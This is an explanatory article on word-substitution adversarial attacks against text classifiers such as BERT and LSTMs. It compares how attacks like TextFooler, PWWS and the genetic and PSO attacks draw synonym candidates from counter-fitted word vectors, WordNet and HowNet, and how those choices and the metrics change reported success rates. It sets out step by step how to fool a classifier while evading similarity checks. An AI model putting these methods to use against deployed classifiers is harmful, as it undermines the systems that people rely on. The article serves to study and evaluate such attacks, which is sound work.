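# Where word-substitution attacks get their synonyms, and how the choice changes their success rates

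## What is a word-substitution attack, and what part does the candidate set play?

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into a few fixed categories, such as film reviews into positive and negative, or e-mails into spam and not spam. A word-substitution attack replaces some of the words in a text with supposed synonyms to make the classifier give a wrong answer, while a human reader would still give the right one. Researchers call the classifier under attack the victim model, and they call a changed text that it misclassifies an adversarial example.

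Word-substitution attacks adapt an idea from image recognition, where a change to the pixels too faint for the eye to see can make a classifier mistake a pig for an airliner. Any change to a text is visible, so the attacker needs another reason to treat the new text as equivalent to the old one. For this, the attacker relies on a list of permitted replacements for each word, called the candidate set. The source and length of that list strongly affect how often an attack succeeds.

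Most of the founding experiments date from 2018 to 2021. The models attacked were usually LSTMs, an older kind of neural network that reads text word by word, and BERT, a 2018 language model that is tiny by today's standards (the common version has 110 million parameters).

### One attack from start to finish

*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), which presents a software library of attacks, gives an example in which replacing one word changes how a BERT classifier rates a review. The classifier rates "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence and "Spotless performance by the actor" negative with 100% confidence. TextFooler, an attack from *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), found this swap.

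TextFooler is a black-box attack. The attacker knows nothing about the victim model's architecture, parameters or training data, and can only send the model texts and read the predicted label and confidence scores. Each text sent is one query.

The attacker first works out which words matter, by deleting each in turn and querying the victim on what is left. The importance of a word $w$ in a text $X$ with label $Y$ is the confidence lost:

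$$I_w = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w})$$

Here $F_Y$ is the victim's confidence in $Y$, and $X_{\setminus w}$ is the text without $w$. If deleting $w$ flips the label, the formula also adds the confidence that the new label gains. The attacker sorts the words by this score and drops the stop words, which are very common words such as "by" and "the". This leaves three words of the review to attack.

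To replace the most important word, the attacker collects up to 50 near neighbours from a set of word vectors, removes those with a different part of speech, and tries each of the others in the sentence. The attacker then compares each new sentence with the original using a sentence encoder, a model that turns a sentence into a vector, and discards candidates that move the vector too far. If any remaining candidate changes the victim model's answer, the attacker keeps the one whose sentence is closest to the original and stops, as happened with "spotless".

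If no candidate flips the victim's answer, the attacker keeps the one that lowers its confidence most and goes on to the next word. The attack fails if it runs out of words before the answer flips. Jin and colleagues give an example against an LSTM, using the sentence "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." The attack changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully". Since the procedure stops at the first flip, the first two of these three swaps must have lowered the LSTM's confidence without changing its answer.

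### Source, filters and search algorithm

This procedure has three parts. A source, here the word vectors, proposes candidates, filters remove some of them, and a search algorithm decides which words to swap and which of the remaining candidates to try. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, describes generating a first set and then filtering it as the standard approach, and calls the best way to build the set an open problem. The TextAttack library calls the three parts the transformation, constraints and search method. It adds a goal function, which defines the attacker's goal as either any wrong label or one particular wrong label. These goals are the same when there are only two classes.

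Six attacks recur in the literature. They take their candidate words from counter-fitted word vectors (adjusted so that synonyms lie close together), the lexical databases WordNet and HowNet, and BERT, which predicts a word from its context. The table follows TextAttack's versions, all of which also leave stop words unchanged.

| Attack | Source | Filters | Search algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic attack (2018) | Counter-fitted vectors | Word distance, language-model score, share of words changed | Genetic algorithm |
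| TextFooler (2019) | Counter-fitted vectors | Word distance, part of speech, sentence similarity | Greedy, by word importance |
| PWWS (2019) | WordNet | None further | Greedy, by word importance |
| PSO attack (2020) | HowNet | Part of speech | Particle swarm |
| BAE (2020) | BERT | Part of speech, sentence similarity | Greedy, by word importance |
| BERT-Attack (2020) | BERT | Sentence similarity, share of words changed | Greedy, by word importance |

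A greedy search makes the best available swap and never undoes it. Genetic and particle-swarm searches keep a population of altered texts, typically 60, and vary and recombine them over about 20 rounds, which requires far more queries.

The search space is the set of all changed texts that the candidate sets and filters allow. A part-of-speech filter can run in advance and leave a fixed list for each word, but what a whole-sentence filter allows depends on the swaps already made. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) found this problem in the genetic attack, which recomputes neighbours and language-model scores from the current text at each step, so one swap can permit or forbid another. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, they based each word's set on the original text instead.

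### The usual datasets

Nearly all the experiments use the same few labelled datasets, and attackers commonly draw about 1,000 test examples from each. Text length varies greatly between datasets. The average lengths here come from Jin and colleagues, except the one for SST-2. *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the PSO attack, provides that figure.

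| Dataset | What the classifier decides | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|
| AG News | Topic of a news item: world, sports, business or science/technology | 43 |
| MR | Whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative | 20 |
| SST-2 | The same, on a different collection of sentences | 17 |
| IMDB | Whether a whole film review is positive or negative | 215 |
| Yelp | Whether a customer review is positive (4–5 stars) or negative (1–2) | 152 |
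| SNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | 8 |

In SNLI each input is a pair of sentences, and attackers usually change only the second, the hypothesis.

### Measuring success

Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs for which the attack changes the classifier's answer without breaking the attack's own rules. The rate can mislead because its denominator may leave out some of the test inputs. TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* describes a run on 200 film reviews, 43 of which the classifier got wrong before the attack. The library skipped those and attacked the other 157, succeeding on 128, for a success rate of 128/157, or 81.5%. (That attack altered letters, but the arithmetic is the same for words.) After-attack accuracy, the share of all inputs that the classifier gets right both before and under attack, was 29/200,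 or 14.5%.

OpenAttack, another library, divides successes by the total number of inputs it receives. Given all 200 reviews, it would report a 64% success rate for the same run if the 43 early mistakes count as failures and 85.5% if they count as successes. It is better to divide by the number of correctly classified inputs. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks* (2021) does this so that accuracy on clean text does not confound the result. If early mistakes counted as failed attacks, the success rate against a classifier that was wrong half the time could never exceed 50%, so the classifier's errors would make it look robust. Zang and colleagues avoid the problem by sampling only correctly classified inputs.

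With that denominator, the success rate follows from the accuracy before the attack, $A$, and after it, $A'$:

$$\text{success rate} = \frac{A - A'}{A}$$

TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy on MR from 86.0% to 11.5%, a success rate of 86.6%. The formula can also help show how a paper calculated its results. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, define the rate over "all texts attempted", which could mean all inputs or only those the model classified correctly before the attack. Their undefended BERT falls from 94.5% to 19.1% under TextFooler, and they report 79.6% success. The formula gives 79.8%, while dividing by all inputs would give 75.4%, so they evidently excluded the texts BERT had already misclassified. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (2023) reports "adversarial accuracy", defined as 100 minus the success rate. For the 200 reviews, that would be 18.5,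 four points above the accuracy after the attack.

Successful attacks are also measured by the average number of queries they use and the share of words they change, which is the number of positions where the two texts differ divided by the length of the text. Against BERT, TextFooler used 166 queries and changed 16.7% of the words on MR; on the much longer IMDB reviews, it used 1,134 queries and changed 6.1%. Some experimenters cap the share of words changed. Zang and colleagues discard any adversarial example with more than 25% of its words changed, which further limits what can count as a success.

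### When a changed text is valid

Jin and colleagues call an adversarial example valid when the victim's answer changes and a similarity score stays above a threshold. A program computes both, so the definition is only as good as the score. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, ask for more, and sort the requirements under four heads, with a line of Shakespeare to show how each can fail:

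- Meaning: the new text must say what the old one said. "Shall I compare thee to a winter's day?" does not.
- Grammar: the swap must not introduce errors, as "Shall I compares thee" does.
- Overlap: the two texts must stay close on the page, which rules out spellings like "5umm3r's".
- Not arousing suspicion: a reader should not guess that someone has tampered with the text. "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the sense and gives itself away.

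How strictly each requirement applies depends on the attacker's purpose. Word swaps usually meet the overlap requirement because they leave most of the text unchanged, but in practice they fail the other three. In TextFooler's successful attacks on MR, "Great character interaction" became "Gargantuan character interaction", "A grating, emaciated flick" became "A grates, lanky flick", and a "surprisingly romantic ride" became a "surprisingly sappy motorbike".

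The substitution must also preserve the correct label, which can change even when the meaning stays the same. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning, but if the task is to tell modern from early modern English, it changes the correct label, so a classifier that changes its prediction has made no mistake. Zang and colleagues therefore report validity separately from success. They define it as the share of successful attacks whose true label human raters find unchanged, and a sizable share of the successful attacks are not valid.

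### How many texts, and whether more candidates always help

Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, give the size of the search space before any filter on whole sentences. If a text has $W$ words and each has $T$ candidates, every position offers $T+1$ choices, counting the original word. The choices multiply, and one combination is the unchanged text, which leaves

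$$(T+1)^W - 1$$

changed texts. For ten words and three candidates each, that is $4^{10}-1 = 1{,}048{,}575$. For ten words and thirteen candidates it is $14^{10}-1$, about $2.9 \times 10^{11}$, or some 276,000 times as many. Both values of $T$ are realistic: Zang and colleagues counted averages of about 3 candidates a word from sparse sources and 11 to 14 from a rich one. Real sets differ in size from word to word, and a stop word that the attacker may not touch contributes a factor of one. Even so, "Perfect performance by the actor", with 50 candidates for each of its three open words, has $51^3-1 = 132{,}650$ variants. Jia and colleagues, who allowed at most eight neighbours a word and filtered those, still found a median of $10^{31}$ possible texts for an IMDB review and a maximum of $10^{271}$.

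If an attacker could try every text in the search space, the attack would succeed exactly when at least one of those texts fooled the victim model. Enlarging the candidate sets without changing the filters would keep every text already in the space, including any that worked, so it could not turn a success into a failure. Over a fixed set of inputs, the success rate could therefore only rise or stay the same. Adding a filter could only lower the rate or leave it unchanged, because a filter only removes texts. This holds whether or not the extra candidates are synonyms, so an attacker who also allowed antonyms would do at least as well by this measure.

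Real attackers cannot try every combination, and with a heuristic search, adding a candidate can make an attack fail. For example, a victim model might be 90% confident in the right label of a two-word text and change its prediction when that confidence falls below 50%. If each word has one candidate, the first swap lowers the confidence to 70% and the second lowers it to 45%, so the attack succeeds. Now suppose the first word gains another candidate, which lowers the confidence to 60%. A greedy search chooses it over the original candidate, but the second swap then lowers the confidence only to 55%. The attack fails because the search does not go back to try the original pair, which is still in the search space.

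Such misses are common. Yoo and colleagues attacked BERT on MR using two search methods with the same HowNet candidates. A greedy search by word importance succeeded 53.6% of the time, while a beam search, which keeps the eight best partial attacks at every step instead of one, succeeded 81.2% of the time. At least a quarter of the reviews therefore had an adversarial version that the greedy search missed. The beam search needed 632 queries per success, compared with 59 for the greedy search.

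A limit on queries can also break the rule, because testing each extra candidate uses a query. Not counting the queries used to rank the words, 100 queries cover ten words with ten candidates each, or two words with fifty. Li and colleagues allowed 50 queries for each word of the text, enough for a greedy search to test 50 candidates for every word, and found that the population-based searches did poorly under this limit. The limit also affects which algorithm looks best. On Yelp and MR, Yoo and colleagues found that the importance-ranked searches led when queries were scarce, but beam search overtook them when more were allowed. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* sets no limit and notes that the field has no established protocol.

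Larger candidate sets generally seem to raise an attack's success rate. When Morris and colleagues rebuilt the PSO attack for TextAttack, they pooled three HowNet synonym lists that the original had kept separate, one per dataset. Success against BERT rose from 78.9% to 91.8% on SNLI, but only from 91.2% to 91.3% on SST-2. They credit the larger sets, though they also attacked their own trained copies of the victim models, which may account for some of the difference.

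The argument holds only if the larger set contains the smaller, as it does when an attacker takes 50 neighbours instead of 10 from the same word vectors. If one source offers three words and another offers thirteen different ones, the only word that works may be among the three. Predicting which of two sources will give the higher success rate therefore requires comparing the sources and the words they propose, not just counting candidates.

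## How are substitutes found with counter-fitted word vectors?

A word vector is a list of numbers, often 300, that represents a word so that a program can compare it with other words. Most methods of computing word vectors are based on the linguist J. R. Firth's remark, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps" (quoted in *exploring word vectors*, a Stanford course exercise). The program processes a very large collection of text and gives similar vectors to words that appear in similar surroundings. GloVe, published in 2014, is a widely used set of such vectors.

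The usual measure of how alike two vectors are is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries, and the bottom is the product of their lengths. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Word vectors computed from surrounding words place "good" and "bad" close together, because both fit into the same sentences ("The acting was good", "The acting was bad"). An attacker who looks for synonyms of "good" by taking the words whose vectors have the highest cosine with it could therefore get "bad". Swapping one for the other is useless against a sentiment classifier, since it changes the correct label. Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*,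 found this problem throughout GloVe. The five nearest neighbours of "expensive" included "cheaper" and "inexpensive", and those of "east" were "west", "north", "south", "southeast" and "northeast".

### Counter-fitting

Mrkšić and colleagues developed counter-fitting for dialogue systems, which need to tell cheap restaurants from expensive ones. The method adjusts trained word vectors using lists of known synonyms and antonyms. It defines the distance between two words as $d(u,v) = 1 - \cos(u,v)$ and looks for new vectors $V'$ that minimize an objective with three terms. Each term uses $\tau(x) = \max(0, x)$ to set negative values to zero.

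One term pushes apart the pairs in the antonym list $A$:

$$AR(V') = \sum_{(u,w)\in A} \tau\big(\delta - d(v'_u, v'_w)\big)$$

With $\delta = 1$, an antonym pair adds to the loss until its vectors are at right angles. For instance, a pair with a cosine similarity of 0.8 has a distance of 0.2 and adds 0.8 to the loss.

Another term pulls together the pairs in the synonym list $S$:

$$SA(V') = \sum_{(u,w)\in S} \tau\big(d(v'_u, v'_w) - \gamma\big)$$

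Here $\gamma = 0$, so synonyms go on adding to the cost until they point in exactly the same direction.

These two terms alone would ignore most of what the original vectors recorded about words in neither list. The last term therefore preserves the original space:

$$VSP(V, V') = \sum_{i}\sum_{j\in N(i)} \tau\big(d(v'_i, v'_j) - d(v_i, v_j)\big)$$

$N(i)$ is the set of words that were within a distance of 0.2 of word $i$ (a cosine of at least 0.8) before the adjustment. The term adds a penalty only when these neighbours end up further apart than they were originally. In the formula, only the antonym list keeps words apart.

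Mrkšić and colleagues minimized the weighted sum $k_1 AR + k_2 SA + k_3 VSP$, giving all three terms equal weight. They ran gradient descent, a method of repeated small adjustments, for 20 passes, and this took under two minutes on a laptop.

Mrkšić and colleagues took the pairs from two lexicons. Their synonyms were word pairs that the Paraphrase Database (PPDB) labels as equivalent, and their antonyms included pairs it labels as mutually exclusive. They used WordNet only for antonyms, and counted two words as antonyms if any sense of one was opposed to any sense of the other. This produced 31,828 synonym pairs and 12,802 antonym pairs for a vocabulary of 76,427 words.

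After counter-fitting, the nearest neighbours of "expensive" in GloVe were "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". The list no longer included antonyms, but "afford" is a verb and could not replace "expensive" in any sentence. The nearest neighbours of "British", previously headed by "American" and "Australian", became "Brits", "London", "BBC", "UK" and "Britain". All of these are closely related to "British", but none is a synonym for it.

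### What the SimLex-999 score measures

The main evidence for counter-fitted vectors is their score on *SimLex-999*, a benchmark that Hill, Reichart and Korhonen (2014) designed to separate similarity from association. Coffee and cups, for example, are associated but not similar. An older benchmark rated them as more similar than a car and a train, so vectors scored better on it if they treated association as similarity.

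SimLex-999 consists of 999 pairs of nouns, verbs or adjectives. Hill and colleagues paid 500 native English speakers to rate the pairs' similarity from 0 to 6, with about 50 people rating each pair. To explain similarity, the instructions gave "cup" and "mug" as synonyms, "alligator" and "crocodile" as near-synonyms, and "car" and "tyre" as merely related. To score a set of vectors, a researcher ranks the pairs by cosine and calculates the rank correlation with the human ratings. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings are the same.

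Counter-fitting raised GloVe's score from 0.41 to 0.58. It also raised the score of Paragram, vectors already trained on paraphrases, from 0.69 to 0.74, the best result at the time. Two human raters agreed with each other at 0.67 on average, but that score is easier to beat because one person's ratings are noisier than an average over many. A fairer comparison is a single rater's agreement with the averaged ratings, which was 0.78, slightly above the best vectors.

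Most of the improvement came from separating antonyms. WordNet's antonyms alone raised GloVe's score to 0.52 and Paragram's all the way to 0.74, while PPDB's synonyms alone raised GloVe's only to 0.46 and left Paragram's slightly worse, at 0.68. Mrkšić and colleagues also looked at 17 pairs that the original Paragram vectors ranked badly. Counter-fitting corrected eight, including "sunset" and "sunrise". Five of the eight were in neither lexicon, so moving the listed words also improved the positions of others. "Groom" and "bride" remained too close, as did "dinner" and "breakfast".

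Jin and colleagues give the SimLex-999 result as their reason for using these vectors in TextFooler. The result supports that choice less than it seems to, because the benchmark tests whether vectors rank 999 chosen word pairs in roughly the right order, without sentence context, whereas an attacker needs every word on a list of near neighbours to be a fair replacement. The lexicons cannot guarantee this either, because they list 31,828 pairs among 76,427 words, which is less than one synonym per word on average. Most of the 50 neighbours TextFooler collects must therefore be on the list because of the original vectors or the indirect effects of the adjustment.

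### Looking up the neighbours

Mrkšić and colleagues had already used their vectors to list substitutes. To help a dialogue system recognise different ways of asking for the same thing, they treated every word within a certain radius of, say, "expensive" as a rephrasing of it, and tuned the radius by testing how well the system then performed. Attackers use much the same procedure, which takes only a few lines in OpenAttack:

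1. Find the word's vector.
2. Calculate its distance from every vector in the vocabulary.
3. Sort the vocabulary by distance and keep the nearest $k$ words.
4. Remove any that are further away than a fixed limit.

The following example looks up substitutes for "good" using counter-fitted vectors. The vectors are invented, and each has length one and three entries instead of 300. The vector for "good" is (0.8, 0.6, 0).

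| Word | Invented vector | Cosine with "good" | Euclidean distance from "good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| great | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.96 | 0.28 |
| fine | (0.48, 0.64, 0.6) | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| decent | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| bad | (0.6, −0.8, 0) | 0 | 1.41 |

For "great", the cosine is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 + 0 × 0 = 0.96. With $k = 3$, the lookup keeps "great", "fine" and "decent". A minimum cosine of 0.7 then removes "decent", while a minimum of 0.5 leaves all three.

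Suppose the vector for "bad" was (0.8, 0.36, 0.48) before counter-fitting. Its cosine with "good" would have been 0.86, placing it second on the list, ahead of "fine". Any threshold that removed "bad" would also have removed "fine", so the attacker has to correct the vectors before the lookup.

OpenAttack and TextAttack count a word's 50 nearest neighbours differently. OpenAttack includes the word itself, at distance zero, so its list contains 49 other words, while TextAttack skips the word and returns 50 others. TextAttack also looks up the lower-case form and then restores the capitals, as when it replaces "Perfect" with "Spotless". "Turkey" the country and "turkey" the bird therefore have the same candidates. This adds to the general problem that a word has one vector for all its senses.

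### Cosine thresholds and Euclidean limits

Some attackers set a minimum cosine, and others set a maximum Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between the tips of two vectors. Unlike cosine, Euclidean distance depends on the vectors' lengths as well as their directions. Doubling the length of the invented vector for "great", to (1.2, 1.6, 0), would leave its cosine with "good" at 0.96 but increase its distance from 0.28 to 1.08.

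When all vectors have length one, the two measures carry the same information, because

$$\|u-v\|^2 = \|u\|^2 + \|v\|^2 - 2\,u\cdot v = 2 - 2\cos(u,v)$$

Both then sort the vocabulary in the same order, and any limit on one can be converted into a limit on the other. The conversion matters because papers and code repeatedly use the number 0.5 with different meanings. The last two columns of the table assume vectors of length one.

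| Attack or library | Limit | Lowest cosine allowed | Widest angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, as Jin and colleagues describe it | Cosine at least 0.7 | 0.7 | 46° |
| TextFooler in TextAttack | Cosine at least 0.5 | 0.5 | 60° |
| Genetic attack, as its paper describes it | Euclidean distance at most 0.5 | 0.875 | 29° |
| Genetic attack in TextAttack | Squared Euclidean distance at most 0.5 | 0.75 | 41° |
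| OpenAttack, default | Euclidean distance below 0.5 | 0.875 | 29° |
| OpenAttack, cosine option | 1 − cosine below 0.5 | 0.5 | 60° |

With the invented vectors, the genetic attack's published limit would allow only "great" as a substitute for "good". TextAttack's version of the same attack would also allow "fine", and TextAttack's TextFooler would allow "great", "fine" and "decent".

Two of these differences arose when programmers turned a paper into code. According to a comment in TextAttack, the TextFooler paper gives a threshold of 0.7, but its released code and some tests point to 0.5. In the genetic attack, TextAttack applies the 0.5 limit to what it calls the "MSE distance", which its code calculates as the sum of the squared differences without taking the square root, so the limit is looser than the one in the paper. In OpenAttack, a user can cause a larger change without altering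 the threshold. OpenAttack's *Substitutes API* gives the defaults as 50 neighbours, a limit of 0.5 and Euclidean distance, and switching only the measure to cosine widens the permitted angle from 29° to 60°. Two experimenters who both report "counter-fitted vectors, threshold 0.5" may therefore have used quite different candidate sets.

### How the genetic attack and TextFooler narrow the list

*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) introduced the genetic attack, which uses few neighbours and a strict distance limit. The attack picks a word at random, finds its eight nearest neighbours in counter-fitted GloVe vectors and drops any more than 0.5 away. A language model trained on a billion words of text scores how well each remaining candidate fits the words around it. The attack keeps the best four, then chooses whichever most raises the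 victim model's confidence in the wrong label. The paper reports no noticeable improvement from using cosine instead of Euclidean distance, as the formula above implies if the vectors had length one.

The attack also picks which words to change with probability proportional to the number of neighbours each has within the limit. A word with many close neighbours is therefore often picked even if it has little effect on the classifier's prediction.

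In one IMDB review, the attack changed "terrible acting, terrible plot, and terrible choice of actors" to "horrific acting, horrific plot, and horrifying choice of actors", "kids" to "youngsters", and "the one part I considered slightly funny" to "the one part I regarded slightly funny". The victim model, an LSTM, went from classifying the review as negative with 78% confidence to classifying it as positive with 60% confidence. The replacements for "terrible" and "kids" are good, but "regarded slightly funny" is ungrammatical. The language-model check could fail to remove "regarded" because it only ranks the candidates against one another, and it keeps them all, however badly they fit, if four or fewer remain after the distance limit.

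Repeated swaps can also weaken the distance limit. The published genetic attack works on the current version of the text, so it can replace a word it has already replaced. Each swap can turn the word's vector by up to 29°, so after two swaps the new word's cosine with the original could be as low as 0.53. TextAttack prevents this by forbidding a second change to the same word.

TextFooler starts with a much longer list, the 50 nearest neighbours of each word by cosine similarity, and relies on the part-of-speech and sentence filters to remove unsuitable candidates. According to Jin and colleagues, the sentence filter compares each new sentence with the text from before that swap. Unlike the genetic attack's ranking, this filter can reject every candidate for a word.

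Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the words they get from the vectors are noisy, and they compare the attack's substitutions with and without the sentence check. In "like a south of the border melrose place", the attack replaced "place" with "mise" without the check and "spot" with it. In "their computer animated faces are very expressive", it replaced "expressive" with "diction" without the check and "affective" with it. The check clearly helped in both cases, but the substitutes still changed the meaning. "Affective" means "relating to emotions", and "Melrose Spot" loses the reference to the television series *Melrose Place*.

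Some attacks still use word vectors to find substitutes. Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026), in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, present GAversary, a genetic attack that proposes replacements from GloVe. They describe this as a departure from earlier genetic attacks, although Alzantot and colleagues also took their candidates from counter-fitted GloVe vectors.

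### Words outside the vocabulary

A lookup works only for words that have a vector. Mrkšić and colleagues took their vocabulary from the most frequent words in a collection of film and television subtitles, so unusual names, misspellings and technical terms are likely to be missing. For a missing word, TextAttack returns an empty list of candidates, and the attack leaves the word unchanged. OpenAttack instead raises an error, which the attack's code must handle. A classifier that relies heavily on missing words may look robust to these attacks only because they have no substitutes to try.

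An attacker can also use the vectors to filter candidates from another source, such as WordNet or a language model. By default, TextAttack's distance filter accepts a swap if either word has no vector, so a candidate that the vectors lack passes without any check on its distance from the original. This makes no difference when the candidates come from the same vectors, since they are all in the vocabulary.

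## How are substitutes found in WordNet and HowNet?

WordNet and HowNet are hand-built databases of word meanings. WordNet covers English and groups words that share a meaning, so an attacker can replace a word with another member of its group. HowNet covers Chinese and English and describes each meaning with a few labels from a fixed list of about 2,000. An attacker treats words with identical labels as synonyms, which yields about four times as many substitutes as WordNet.

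### WordNet's synsets

WordNet groups words into synsets, which are sets of words that share one sense. A word with several senses belongs to several synsets. NLTK's *Sample usage for wordnet* lists eight for "dog". (NLTK is the Python library that TextAttack and OpenAttack use to read WordNet.) One of the eight is for the animal, and others contain "frump" (a dowdy woman), "cad", "frank" (the sausage), "pawl" (the catch in a ratchet), "andiron" (a metal support for logs in a fireplace) and the verb "chase".

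Attackers usually pool the members of all a word's synsets, without working out which sense the sentence uses. This works especially poorly for "dog", because WordNet's only other names for the animal are "domestic dog" and "Canis familiaris". An attack that accepts only single words therefore has no correct substitute for "dog" in "The dog barked", but it can still try "andiron", a synonym for another sense of the word.

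### How PWWS chooses its candidates

The best-known attack to use WordNet is PWWS, short for "probability weighted word saliency", which Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, introduced. It works as follows:

1. For each word in the text, collect every synonym in WordNet.
2. Put each candidate into the original text on its own and query the victim model. Keep the candidate that most lowers the model's confidence in the correct label, and call the loss $\Delta P_i$.
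3. Replace each original word with a marker for an unknown word and measure the loss of confidence again. This is the word's saliency, $S_i$.
4. Score each word by combining the two losses:

$$H_i = \frac{e^{S_i}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}} \cdot \Delta P_i$$

5. Make the chosen swaps in descending order of $H_i$ until the model's answer changes.

The fraction in the formula turns the saliencies into weights that add up to one. The attack therefore replaces a word early if the model relies on it and it has a damaging substitute. Testing every candidate is practical because WordNet's lists are short. A sentence of 20 words with three candidates each needs 60 queries for the candidates and 20 for the saliencies.

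PWWS does not check a candidate's part of speech, its sense or its effect on the whole sentence. Some of its swaps are good anyway, such as "nuclear" to "atomic", which changed the classifier's label for a story about South Korea's uranium experiments from science and technology to world news. A more doubtful swap turned "this movie was funny as hell" into "this movie was laughable as hell" in a film review, and the label changed from positive to negative. "Laughable" usually means ridiculous, so that change was partly justified.

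Ren and colleagues also print the output of four simpler WordNet-based attacks, which change many more words. In one review, "a small love story" became "a belittled honey taradiddle". "Honey" is a synonym of "love" as a term of endearment, and a taradiddle is a story in the sense of a fib. In the same review, "makes no sense" became "makes no mother" and "this movie" became "this motion", although neither replacement is a synonym of the original word in any sense. They are evidently the first words of "mother wit" and "motion picture", which WordNet lists as synonyms of "sense" and "movie".

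### Named entities from the other classes

WordNet has few synonyms for names and numbers, so PWWS gives each named entity one extra candidate. It counts people, places, organisations and numbers as named entities. The candidate is the most frequent entity of the same type in texts from the other classes.

For negative film reviews, the substitute number was 7, the most common number in positive reviews. In one review, "i gave this movie 1/10!" became "i gave this movie 7!", and this swap alone made the classifier call the review positive with 90% confidence. The swap changed the worst possible rating to a good one, so it gave the classifier real evidence for the wrong label. IMDB's positive class consists of reviews that gave the film at least seven out of ten, so a 7 in the text comes close to stating the label.

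In another review, "it took me three attempts to get through this movie" became "it took me 7 attempts", and the classifier's prediction again changed to positive. A human reader would still call the review negative, perhaps more confidently than before. The attack exposed a real weakness in the classifier, which apparently treated any 7 as a sign of praise. But the attacker found this weakness by counting words in labelled reviews, and a synonym dictionary could not have provided those counts. The accuracies that Ren and colleagues report for PWWS reflect both these swaps and the synonym swaps.

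Their formula for choosing the entity also differs from their examples. The formula excludes every entity that occurs in texts of the true class. That would almost certainly rule out 7, since the negative review with the 1/10 rating also includes a rating of "7 or 8 out of 10" for the photography. The examples simply use the most common entity in the opposite class.

TextAttack's version of PWWS omits the entity swap because the swap requires the full dataset and the true labels in advance. Results from this version are therefore not directly comparable with the published ones.

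### Sememes in HowNet

Zhendong Dong and his son Qiang Dong built HowNet in the 1990s (Qi, Yang and colleagues, 2019, *OpenHowNet*). It labels each sense of a word with sememes, which in linguistics are the smallest units of meaning. "Man", for example, combines "human", "male" and "adult", while "boy" combines "human", "male" and "child". The Dongs derived their list of sememes by analysing the meanings of thousands of Chinese characters. The January 2019 version applies 2,187 sememes to 229,767 senses, and covers 127,266 Chinese words and 104,025 English ones.

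HowNet labels each sense of a word separately. "Apple" has four senses: the fruit, the tree, the computer and the phone. The fruit sense has only the label "fruit", while the tree sense has "tree", "fruit" and "reproduce". HowNet also records how these labels, called sememes, relate to one another, so each sense has a small tree of sememes.

*Automatic Construction of Sememe Knowledge Bases via Dictionaries* (2021) contrasts this with WordNet, which explains a word by its relations to other words, such as "is a kind of" or "is a part of". WordNet's compilers decided which words were synonyms, whereas an attacker using HowNet has to infer synonyms from matching labels.

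Zang and colleagues based the PSO attack on that inference. Their rule allows word $w$ to replace word $w^*$, or the reverse, if at least one sense of each has the same sememes. Writing $M(s)$ for the sememes of sense $s$, the condition is

$$M(s) = M(s^*) \quad \text{for some sense } s \text{ of } w \text{ and some sense } s^* \text{ of } w^*$$

The attack replaces only content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs), and the substitute must have the same part of speech as the original. The attack reduces each word to its dictionary form, looks up a substitute, and inflects the substitute to match the original word. For example, it reduces "pies" to "pie", finds "cake", and puts "cakes" in the sentence.

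The part-of-speech rule separates some senses of a word. *Improving Sequence Modeling Ability of Recurrent Neural Networks via Sememes* (2019) shows that one sense of "cardinal" has only the label "important", while the churchman sense has "human", "religion", "official" and "ProperName". The first is an adjective and the second a noun, so a part-of-speech tag is enough to choose between them. But all four senses of "apple" are nouns, so the attack could replace "apple", meaning the fruit, with any noun that shares the labels of the computer sense.

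### "Pie" in both resources

Zang and colleagues compare the sources on a sentence from SST-2: "She breaks the pie dish and screams out that she is not handicapped."

| Source | Substitutes for "pie" |
|---|---|
| Counter-fitted vectors with the genetic attack's filters | tart, pizza, apple, shoemaker, cake, cheesecake |
| WordNet | none |
| HowNet | cheese, popcorn, ham, cream, break, cake, pizza, chocolate and 55 more |

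WordNet has no synonym for "pie", so an attack that uses WordNet can't replace the word. The vectors give "tart", which is close in meaning, and "shoemaker", presumably because "cobbler" means both a fruit pie and a person who mends shoes. HowNet gives 63 words, and most of those shown are other foods.

Zang and colleagues consider many of the HowNet words appropriate. They also argue that sememes avoid a fault of word vectors and language models, which propose words, such as "cheese" and "ham", that are related to the original but not similar to it. The argument assumes that words with the same sememes have the same meaning, which could be true only if the sememe labels were detailed enough to distinguish a pie from a ham.

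A word's sememes are usually not enough to distinguish it from similar words. *Lexical Sememe Prediction using Dictionary Definitions by Capturing Local Semantic Correspondence* (2020) counted an average of 3.00 sememes per English word and 2.57 per Chinese word, after leaving out the rarest sememes. The Dongs evidently gave many foods the same general labels, just as they gave the apple nothing more specific than "fruit", even though a list of 2,187 sememes allows more than a billion different sets of three.

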